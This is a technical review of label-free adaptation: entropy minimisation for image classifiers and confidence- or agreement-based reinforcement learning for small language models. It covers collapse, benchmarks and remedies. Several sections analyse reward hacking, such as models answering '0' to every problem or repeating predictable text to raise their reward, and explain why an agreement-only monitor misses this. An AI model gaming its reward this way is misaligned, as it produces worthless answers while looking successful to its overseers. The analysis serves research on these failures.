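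Wang and colleagues argued that minimising entropy requires less care than optimising other label-free objectives, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Too much progress on a rotation task can interfere with classification, whereas entropy depends directly on the class predictions. Their online method accordingly has no stopping rule and keeps adapting the model for as long as images arrive.

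### Gains without correct predictions

The original intuition for Tent was that confident predictions are more often correct, so making them more confident mostly reinforces correct answers. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing images the model already classified correctly. They split ImageNet photographs with moderate noise into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. Before running Tent, they filtered the adaptation set by how highly the unadapted model ranked each image's true class.

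| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| All those the model classified correctly | 10.50 points |
| All those with the true class in the model's top ten | 7.88 points |

Removing every correctly classified image cut the adaptation set by 45 per cent and eliminated many of the most confident predictions. The removed images had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the full set. Adapting on the remaining images still produced 85 per cent of the gain. The last row also excludes every image whose true class was among the model's top ten predictions, and 64 per cent of the gain remained.

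Reinforcing correct predictions therefore cannot be the main source of the gain in this test. Some predictions may have become correct during adaptation and then gained confidence, but all of them started out wrong. The gain more likely arises because γ and β affect all images, so a step that raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer can still improve the features it computes for other images. This fits the low-density argument, in which unlabelled images help by showing where the groups lie, even if the model labels the groups incorrectly. But the experiment covers only 1,000 steps on one moderate corruption, and correct starting predictions may matter more under a severe shift.

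Press and colleagues then ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on three collections of altered ImageNet images and tracked the embeddings, the feature vectors the network computes before its final layer. They measured how tight and well separated the embedding clusters were, and how far the cluster centres were from the average embeddings of the same classes in ordinary photographs.

At first, the embeddings form tighter clusters near the ordinary class averages, and accuracy rises. Changes in cluster quality and accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 in this phase. Later, the clusters move away from the class averages, and accuracy falls. Changes in this distance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.79 in the later phase. Accuracy began to fall at a different step for each dataset.

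Cluster quality improved in more than 98 per cent of cases across both phases, so it is no better than entropy for detecting the turning point. The distance to the class averages can be used to detect it, but measuring that distance requires labelled images from the original distribution, which a developer adapting someone else's model may not have. Press and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation.

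### Collapse on long streams

Early tests of Tent usually restarted the model for each corruption, but a deployed camera may run for months. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, enough for about 117,000 updates. One corruption gradually replaces another, such as fog turning to rain, while the difficulty for an unadapted network stays roughly constant. The table gives average accuracies for a ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

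| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA minimises entropy only on images whose predictions are confident and differ from the average of earlier predictions. EATA adds a penalty for moving γ and β away from their original values. RDumb uses the same loss as ETA but restores the original γ and β every 1,000 steps.

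Recomputing μ and σ without optimising anything never caused a collapse, so the entropy step caused Tent's. The length of the test also mattered, as ETA averaged 43.8 per cent and showed no sign of collapse on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long.

A two-dimensional toy model reproduces both success and collapse. Each class forms a group of points. The test data are slightly rotated and have extra noise, mostly in a direction roughly perpendicular to the one that separates the classes. The model has one normalisation layer followed by logistic regression, and Tent adjusts only that layer's two scales. With moderate noise, accuracy rises and stays high. With much stronger noise, accuracy first rises as the model passes through the best settings for the new data, then collapses as entropy continues to fall.

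Minimising entropy can favour strong noise over a weaker signal. Suppose that a signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that unrelated noise is +5 or −5. If the difference between the logits equals the signal, every prediction is correct and the entropy is 0.58. If it equals the noise, half the predictions are correct and the entropy is 0.04. Noise of only ±0.5 would give an entropy of 0.66, so minimising entropy would favour the signal.

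The toy model also predicts that the adapted scales keep growing. They did in a real ResNet-50, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring the size of the weights would give a late warning.

### Periodic resets

RDumb's resets work because adaptation is fast. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset removes whatever damage has built up, and predictions are weaker for only a short period afterwards.

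The interval between resets made little difference once it was long enough. On the tuning data, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7 per cent with one every 1,000 and 46.4 per cent with one every 2,000. But choosing the interval this way required labels, and a stream on which a model collapses within a few hundred steps would need a shorter interval.

On the medium benchmark, RDumb's resets also outperformed EATA's more elaborate protection for seven of nine networks, by an average of 4.5 points. For the other two, RDumb was worse by an average of 0.25 points. With one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, RDumb reached 50.2 per cent accuracy, while EATA reached 38.5 per cent, below the unadapted model's 42.0 per cent. Doubling EATA's penalty on weight changes lowered its accuracy further, to 16.5 per cent.

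Resets on a fixed schedule happen whether or not the model needs them, and a full reset erases useful learning along with the errors. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) therefore proposes choosing when to reset and which part of the network to restore. It also adds a regulariser to recover important knowledge that a reset removes.

### Filters, flat minima and robust losses

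Other remedies try to prevent the collapse itself. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined a network as Tent adapted it to severely noisy images. The network gradually came to assign every image to the same class. Around the start of this collapse, the gradient's size rose suddenly and then fell almost to zero. Under milder noise, it stayed within a stable range. They concluded that a few images with large gradients can cause this collapse.

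Removing images by gradient size would need a different threshold for each network and shift. The SAR method filters by entropy instead, because the range of entropy depends only on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, SAR excludes any image with entropy above 0.4 × ln 1,000, or about 2.76. In one test on severe noise, only about a quarter of the images passed the filter.

Some confident images also have large gradients, so SAR looks for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the entropy. It replaces the entropy E(θ) with the worst value nearby:

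E_SA(θ) = max E(θ + ε), over all ε with length at most ρ

SAR finds the small change ε to the weights θ that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient at θ + ε, and applies the resulting update to θ. This makes one disruptive image less likely to move the model into a region where its predictions change sharply.

SAR's filter keeps mainly the confident images, yet Press and colleagues found in 2024 that removing such images did little harm. The results are compatible because that experiment measured gains under a moderate shift, where uncertain images did no lasting damage. SAR's filter is most useful under severe shifts, where uncertain images can start a collapse.

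A strict threshold discards whatever the model could have learned from the rejected images. This matters most when images arrive one at a time. Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023), in *REALM*, found that Tent with a batch size of one soon assigned every noisy CIFAR-10 image to the same class. They show that a threshold filter amounts to minimising min(E, λ), which is flat above the threshold λ, so uncertain images contribute no gradient.

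REALM replaces this with a smooth function of the entropy whose slope falls gradually as entropy rises. At one setting of the function's shape, the weight on an image's entropy gradient is proportional to 1/√(1 + E/λ), so an image with entropy 3λ counts half as much as one with entropy near zero. REALM adjusts both the shape and λ during adaptation. Seto and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

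### Low entropy as an alarm

SAR also keeps a moving average of the entropy it minimises, as a safeguard against collapse. If this average falls below a small threshold, SAR restores the original γ and β, because collapsed models produce extremely low entropy.

Niu and colleagues added SAR's components one at a time to a vision transformer. They used severely corrupted ImageNet images sorted by class, so that the model received all the images of one class before any of the next.

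| Method | Average of 15 corruptions | Snow | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Entropy only | 47.6% | 10.1% | 14.7% |
| With filter | 53.1% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| With filter and flat minima | 54.5% | 19.7% | 22.1% |
| With filter, flat minima and reset | 58.2% | 49.1% | 48.3% |

The reset kept the model from failing on snow and frost, and made almost no difference on the other 13 corruptions. With entropy alone, the model did worse on snow and frost than with no adaptation, even though its average looks like a clear success.

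Some failures also do not trigger the reset. On a ResNet-50, average accuracy was 37.0 per cent with or without it. On images with an elastic distortion, accuracy was 9.2 per cent in both cases, about half the unadapted network's 18.7 per cent. A model can evidently lose much of its accuracy before its entropy is low enough to trigger a reset.

### Diversity terms and features

To discourage collapse to one class, information maximisation adds a term that rewards varied predictions by raising the entropy of the average prediction. With small batches, this term can work against confidence. Suppose a batch has 64 images and there are 1,000 classes. Even if every prediction is certain and different, the average prediction covers only 64 classes and has an entropy of 4.16, against a maximum of 6.91. The model can raise the entropy further only by spreading probability over classes that are not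 in the batch.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, therefore measure bias in the network's features. They average the feature vectors and pass this average to the final layer to get a prediction p′. The bias, which they call inequity, is

I = ln K − H(p′)

The term is zero when the average feature vector gives all K classes equal probability. Individual predictions can still be certain, because the term constrains only that average.

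They compared the two terms on severely corrupted ImageNet images under mild conditions, without the small batches, mixed corruptions or sorted classes of their harder tests.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 25.1% | 47.9% |
| Tent with information maximisation | 38.2% | 53.8% |
| Tent with inequity penalty | 48.9% | 59.3% |

Information maximisation and the inequity penalty both improved accuracy on average. The inequity penalty improved it on all 15 corruptions, but information maximisation sometimes lowered it on corruptions where Tent had not collapsed.

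Inequity may also give an earlier warning than entropy. When Tent collapsed on severe noise, inequity grew faster and faster early in adaptation, but it stayed stable under milder noise. A second measure, redundancy, is high when different features vary together. It stayed stable while accuracy was improving and rose sharply when the collapse began.

The full method, SAR², combines SAR with penalties on inequity and redundancy. It computes them from a stored average feature vector for each predicted class, so they work even with one image per batch. In the hardest test, a model adapted to 15 severe corruptions in succession, with the images sorted by class and no reset between corruptions. On the ResNet-50, Tent's average accuracy was 0.4 per cent, SAR's 27.4 per cent and SAR²'s 49.3 per cent, against 30.6 per cent without adaptation. Across all of the paper's experiments, the low-entropy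 reset triggered three times for SAR and never for SAR². But high inequity is a warning sign, and once training has penalised it, a low value is weaker evidence that the model is healthy.

Whether adaptation works can depend on the state of the features at the start. On noisy, class-sorted images, Tent reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9 to 2.6 per cent. When Niu and colleagues first took six steps to reduce inequity and redundancy in the features, Tent reached 33.5 per cent with the same entropy objective.

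### Harm under mild shifts

Recent evidence from smaller images is more favourable. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, restarting the model for each one. Tent raised accuracy over the unadapted network by an average of 13.29 points, recomputing μ and σ alone by 12.17 points, and their version of EATA by 12.25 points. Tent's entropy step therefore added about 1.1 points on average. It added 3.3 points on the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, where accuracy was 27.1 per cent without adaptation, 63.7 per cent with new μ and σ, and 67.0 per cent with Tent.

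Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, all mild changes such as slight brightening or light fog, where the unadapted network was already right at least 90 per cent of the time. Most of this loss came from the normalisation step, which recomputes μ and σ, rather than from minimising entropy. On slightly brightened images, recomputing them alone lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, and Tent lowered it by 1.14. The normalisation step alone lowered accuracy in seven conditions, one more than Tent.

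EATA's results were almost the same as those of recomputing μ and σ, which Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute to its filter for unreliable images. A more likely cause is its second filter, which rejects an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the average of earlier accepted predictions is above 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the filter rejects everything. With 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of only 0.03 and passes. EATA's results here are therefore weak evidence about filtering by entropy.

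Without resets, none of the three methods collapsed on a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six severe corruptions. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4 per cent the first time the noise appeared to 76.4 per cent the second time.

### Stream length, batch size and class balance

A stream of 256 batches is too short to rule out the failures reported in *RDumb*, where the first reset comes after 1,000 steps. But length alone doesn't explain the difference, because Press and colleagues also ran Tent on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images in 2023 and it did not collapse.

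Long streams seem dangerous mainly when the shift makes many of the model's predictions wrong. With new μ and σ, the CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 study correctly classified about 80 per cent of the most severely corrupted images, while the ResNet-50 in *RDumb* correctly classified 28 per cent of the medium stream. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof, which assumes a fairly accurate starting classifier. But CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting accuracy from that of the number of classes.

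Batch size and class balance matter most for networks with batch normalisation, which take μ and σ from the current batch. A single image gives poor estimates, and a batch containing only beagles gives biased estimates because subtracting their mean removes some of what distinguishes beagles from other classes. Group and layer normalisation avoid both problems by computing μ and σ separately for each image. The table gives the average accuracy that Niu and colleagues measured in 2023 for Tent on severely corrupted ImageNet images.

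| Test stream | ResNet-50, batch normalisation | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Images sorted by class | 2.1% | 22.0% | 47.3% |
| One image per batch | 0.1% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| 15 corruptions mixed together | 2.3% | 13.4% | 16.5% |

Under the mild conditions in the 2025 paper, Tent reached 25.1 and 47.9 per cent on the last two networks, and sorting the classes or using single images made little difference. Mixing the corruptions was much more harmful, but the mixed stream was also 15 times as long as the stream for a single corruption, so either the mixing or the length could be responsible. Severity also mattered. With milder corruptions in a mixed stream of the same length, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8 to 70.2 per cent but lowered that of the ResNet-50 with group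 normalisation from 54.0 to 33.1 per cent.

Batch size also matters because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent's accuracy on six corruptions rose from 83.8 per cent with batches of 32 to 85.1 per cent with batches of 128, then fell to 84.8 per cent with batches of 512. When they only recomputed μ and σ, accuracy kept rising up to batches of 512. They suggest that the largest batches gave Tent better estimates of μ and σ but too few entropy steps, though they did not vary the number of steps separately.

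Even when batch size, class order and severity are the same, the outcome can be hard to predict. On class-sorted images with severe noise, the transformer's starting accuracy was similar for Gaussian and shot noise, but Tent raised it from 9.4 to 32.7 per cent on Gaussian noise and lowered it from 6.7 to 1.4 per cent on shot noise.

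## Experiments that reward language models for confidence or agreement

Reinforcement learning can optimise a label-free statistic in a language model that writes out long solutions. Like Tent, most methods that do this have no term in their objective that uses labels. Researchers have tested them mainly on mathematics problems with short final answers that a program can check afterwards. The models discussed here have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

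### How an intrinsic reward works

Reinforcement learning makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A common algorithm for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses, often eight, to each problem in a batch.
2. Give each response a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's "advantage".
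4. Change the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

In ordinary training on mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward replaces this check with a number computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities. Suppose five of eight responses give the answer 12, two give 7 and one gives 5. Majority voting gives each response that answers 12 a reward of 1 and the others 0. The resulting advantages are 0.72 and −1.21 respectively, whether or not 12 is correct.

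Step 3 also removes the scale of the reward. If all eight responses agree, majority voting gives each one an advantage of zero, so that problem no longer changes the model. But confidence scores almost never tie, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even small differences into advantages of ordinary size. A confidence reward can therefore keep changing the model after it has settled on an answer.

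### Five rewards

For a response of T tokens, let pₜ be the model's distribution over the vocabulary at step t, yₜ the token it generated, and u the uniform distribution. The table lists five rewards that He and colleagues compared, with methods that use them.

| Reward | Methods | Value for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | (1/T) Σ KL(u‖pₜ) |
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) |
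| Average log-probability | EM-RL | (1/T) Σ ln pₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | RLSC | Π pₜ(yₜ) |
| Majority vote | TTRL, SRT | 1 if the final answer is the group's most common, otherwise 0 |

Rewarding self-certainty does the opposite of label smoothing, which penalises the same quantity. Rewarding negative token entropy likewise does the opposite of the confidence penalty. Negative entropy cannot rise above zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit because the probabilities of unlikely tokens can always shrink further.

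A model rewarded for sequence probability can get a much higher reward by writing less. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.37, and one of 500 tokens has 0.007. Rewards averaged over tokens avoid this problem, but a model can increase them by repeating itself, because repeated text is predictable. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 predictable tokens with an entropy of 0.02 reduces the average to 0.26, which raises the reward.

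### Early gains

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues introduced Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which uses majority voting, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra training on mathematics, separately on three sets of problems: MATH, past papers from the AIME (a US mathematics competition), and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems drawn mostly from a competition training site. Each step used 16 problems and 32 responses per problem.

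They tested the model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. Whichever set they trained on, the model's average score peaked at about twice the original model's. With MATH and the past AIME papers, this peak matched the one reached by training on correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, SRT achieved about 75 per cent of the final performance reached by training on correct answers.

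In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on smaller models. They trained the models on MATH for 115 steps and tested them on 12 benchmarks in mathematics and science. The table gives average accuracies.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | TTRL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
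| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Training with majority voting (the TTRL column) scores within about half a point of training on correct answers for all three models. Intuitor does nearly as well on the two Qwen models but adds almost nothing to Llama's score.

Lu and colleagues chose every trained checkpoint in this table by its accuracy on labelled problems from MATH's test set. That test set includes MATH500, one of the 12 benchmarks. SRT's peaks also come from scores on problems with known answers. Both sets of results therefore show how good a checkpoint the training can produce, but not whether a developer could find it without labels.

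### Declines after the peak

On DAPO, SRT's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while accuracy continued to improve with training on correct answers. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found an earlier turning point in accuracy when they rewarded models for self-certainty, negative token entropy or average log-probability. They trained base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, on MATH. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and improved throughout training.

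Step counts are hard to compare because batch sizes differ. By its peak, SRT had used between 6,400 and 9,600 problems, counting repeats, while the models in *No Free Lunch* had used about 2,560. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its accuracy was 73.4 per cent after 30 steps, or 1,920 problems, and zero after 80. Its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 over the same period.

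He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of the five rewards, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the number of responses per problem. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

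Rewarding sequence probability led to very short answers, and both averaged token rewards led to repetition. He et al. suggest that averaging log-probabilities would probably remove the bias towards brevity. But that average is one of the two rewards that led to repetition, so the change may only replace short answers with repetitive ones.

Models trained with self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly in these tests, and neither reward caused collapse within one pass. Self-certainty is not safe in general, though, since Qwen3-1.7B collapsed rapidly under Intuitor. The ranking of the rewards seems to depend on the model, the data and the training settings.

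### Why accuracy can rise before it falls

Lu and colleagues built a small example in which rewarding self-certainty first helps and then does harm. A model can begin its response in three ways. The most common leads to a wrong answer with low certainty, a less common one leads to the correct answer with medium certainty, and a rare one leads to a wrong answer with high certainty. Training multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ) and rescales them to sum to one, where θ grows during training.

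| θ | Common wrong answer | Correct answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the common wrong answer to the correct one. Once that wrong answer is rare, it mainly moves probability from the correct answer to the more certain wrong one. The chance of a correct response peaks at 52 per cent and then falls towards zero, while average self-certainty keeps rising.

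The example proves that a rise and fall is possible even when every update is small, but not that real models decline for this reason. It also shows that early success is weak evidence of later safety, because the response that eventually takes over appears only once in a hundred samples at the start.

Lu and colleagues give an example of high certainty in a flawed solution. The problem asked for the sum of the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), and then for the sum of the proper divisors of the result. A late Intuitor checkpoint calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It checked the list repeatedly without detecting the omission and gave a wrong answer. Its average self-certainty was 101.6, higher than the 93.7 of an earlier checkpoint that had solved the problem correctly.

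### The same answer to every problem

Training with majority voting can also end in the degenerate solution described earlier, where the model gives the same answer to every problem. SRT eventually produced almost exactly this behaviour on DAPO. The model's responses became nearly random strings of tokens, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped and the model's distance from the original model rose sharply.

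Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority voting. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model worked out the correct results for a problem about the mass of sucrose in a solution (68.4 grams) and another about the maximum speed of a wheel (τ₀/k), but gave 0 as its final answer to both. Each response earned the full reward because all the responses in its group agreed.

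After training, the science model could still solve these problems but did not report its results, whereas the SRT model no longer wrote coherent solutions. A monitor that tracked only agreement would have given both a perfect score.

The sharpening theorem assumes that each problem's majority answer stays the same, so it does not describe this collapse to one answer. The collapse requires the majority answer to change on many problems, which can happen if rewarding "0" on one problem makes "0" more likely on others.

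### Small training sets and fixed labels

He and colleagues found that the number of training problems strongly affects whether training with majority voting collapses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO, running each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

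With 32 problems, the model saw each one 600 times, while with 16,384 it saw each about once. Repetition limits the danger because it soon makes all the responses to a problem agree, and the advantages then become zero. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the model's responses still differ. He et al. offer the related explanation that a small set changes only the model's behaviour on those problems, while a large one changes its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence from the original of 0.057, about half that of the model trained on 512.

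This stability makes majority voting more suitable for test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the unlabelled problems it has to solve. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC problems, accuracy rose and then held steady, and it also rose on AIME problems outside the training set. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although the gains soon levelled off.

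Shafayat and colleagues also tried two ways of making larger training sets safer. One was to use the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT. Because the labels differ between problems, a model can no longer earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. But wrong labels are never corrected, so the original model's errors still limit what the model can learn from training.

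Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the original model's accuracy, which requires labels, or by how often its responses agreed, which does not. Both subsets delayed the collapse, and the model was still performing well after three passes. It reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on correct answers to the whole set. The smaller number of problems cannot alone explain the delay, because a third of DAPO is about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 that led to collapse in He and colleagues' tests. However, the two studies used different models, and the one used by Shafayat and colleagues was larger and had extra training on mathematics.

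### Transfer to other problems and domains

A model can improve on the problems it trains on without improving on others. SRT's gains on AIME and AMC show transfer to new problems, but those problems are still competition mathematics. A stronger test is whether training on mathematics improves performance on other kinds of task.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH. The table gives accuracies on MATH500 and four tests that are only partly about mathematics or not about it at all. LiveCode tests writing programs, CRUX tests reasoning about what programs do, IFEval tests following instructions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

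| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 72.4% | 80.2% | 79.8% | 82.6% |
| LiveCode | 23.4% | 27.2% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| CRUX | 54.8% | 64.4% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| IFEval | 50.9% | 51.0% | 51.8% | 52.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9% | 54.2% | 56.9% | 57.1% |

Both intrinsic rewards raised accuracy on all five tests, and rewarding majority answers did about as well as rewarding correct ones on the two programming tests. Every reward improved instruction following slightly.

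Average scores can also hide losses on individual benchmarks. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Intuitor raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on olympiad problems from 32.9 to 44.3 per cent. But accuracy fell from 88.1 to 82.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 24.1 to 22.3 per cent on SciBench, a set of university science problems. These figures are for the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, before the model collapsed.

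Results are worse for models without much relevant background. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 mathematics or science problems. With majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B achieved lasting gains, and it did so in both subjects. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. They had also used labels to remove problems that a model solved on all or none of 16 attempts, which a developer without labels could not have done.

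He et al. examined transfer between individual problems. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. For 22 problems, training increased the model's confidence without changing whether its preferred answer was correct. The preferred answer changed from wrong to correct for two problems and from correct to wrong for one.

They then trained the model on each of six problems separately, choosing problems for which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously answered incorrectly. But these two problems had also changed from wrong to correct in the first experiment, so they were unusually favourable tests. They also came from the same dataset as the training problems, so the result is not evidence about out-of-distribution data.

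A larger experiment used 32 DAPO problems on which nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, none of the majority answers on these problems were correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. Because the training could not have taught the model the right answers to these problems, the improvement must have come from a more general change, such as a better answer format or a stronger tendency to give the answers it already preferred.

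### Rival explanations for the gains

The model's existing knowledge explains part of the difference between models. Rahman and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B, before reinforcement learning, on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning. Majority voting then produced substantial gains, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version did not improve. Majority voting did not produce these gains when they used the same mathematical text but left the reasoning out of the worked solutions.

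This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many ways. But the final answers in the worked solutions were known to be correct, so the label-free stage succeeded only after a stage that depended on labels.

He and colleagues also found that a model's earlier training affects stability. With majority voting, the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost stopped matching the correct answers by step 200. For a related model trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions, more than 80 per cent of the rewards stayed correct throughout the run. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved first and collapsed later. He and colleagues use such differences to predict which models will benefit from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

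Format learning is another explanation, because automatic graders usually require the final answer in a particular format that base models often fail to use. *No Free Lunch* separates correct answers from correctly formatted ones for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500.

| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
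| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that accepts only correctly formatted answers would report a gain of 28 problems after 20 steps. But the total number of correct answers fell by two, so the model had improved its formatting and not its problem-solving. By step 40, it had lost the gain from formatting and was solving fewer problems than before training. (The paper's text gives the final total as 235, but its categories add up to 261.)

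Other results fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4 per cent on MATH500 but only 27.8 per cent on GSM8K, which has easier, school-level problems. After training with self-certainty, it scored 80.7 per cent on GSM8K. The model probably scored low at first more because it failed to finish or present its answers properly than because it couldn't solve the problems.

If base models gain mainly by learning the format, instruction-tuned models should gain less, because they have already learned it. *No Free Lunch* tested this by mixing the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Self-certainty training helped when the instruction-tuned share was 15 per cent or less, but had little or no effect at 20 per cent or for the fully instruction-tuned model. The mixtures also differed in initial entropy, which the paper presents as the more important factor,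 so this experiment cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of already knowing the format.

Format learning is unlikely to explain all the gains. Qwen3-1.7B already scored 88.1 per cent on GSM8K before Intuitor training, so it could usually format an answer correctly, yet its accuracy on olympiad problems rose by more than 11 points. Format may still have mattered on longer solutions, which are more likely to reach the length limit before giving an answer.

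Benchmark contamination is also possible. If a model saw the test problems and answers during its original training, sharpening could make it recall those answers more reliably, which would look like better reasoning. Lu and colleagues' AIME results offer a partial check, because the 2025 and 2026 problems are newer than the model tested, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With Intuitor, its accuracy on them rose from 4.8 to 6.9 per cent, much less than its rise from 50.0 to 65.3 per cent on MATH500. The AIME problems are also much harder, so the smaller gain does not prove contamination. A better test would compare old and new problems of equal difficulty.

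Spurious rewards, which carry little or no information about correctness, pose the most serious challenge. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes matched the gains from correct ones, often in Qwen models but not in others. In their own tests, they replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels corrupted, while Llama models got worse once the share reached 50 per cent.

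Qwen models also improve with very few training problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight correctly labelled problems raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 29.7 points. A model cannot learn much mathematics from eight problems, so the training must mainly bring out abilities it already had.

An early gain in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that rewarding confidence or agreement helped. The experiment needs a control run with random rewards and the same number of steps. If the control improves as much, rewarding confidence or agreement added nothing. Results from other model families, and on tasks whose format the model already knows, would also be stronger evidence.

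### Co-rewarding

Co-rewarding is designed to prevent collapse by basing the reward on something other than the model's current answers to the same question. Co-rewarding-I rewords each question and uses the majority answer to one wording as the label for the other. Co-rewarding-II takes its majority answers from a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the trained model's weights and change more and more slowly as training continues. Co-rewarding-III combines both methods.

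Rewording a question penalises answers that depend on its superficial details. But a model that answers "0" to everything still gets the full reward, because its answers to both wordings match. The slow teacher provides more protection. If the trained model suddenly starts answering "0", the teacher still gives its earlier answers, so answering "0" gets little reward. This protection weakens if the model keeps answering "0" long enough for the teacher to start doing the same.

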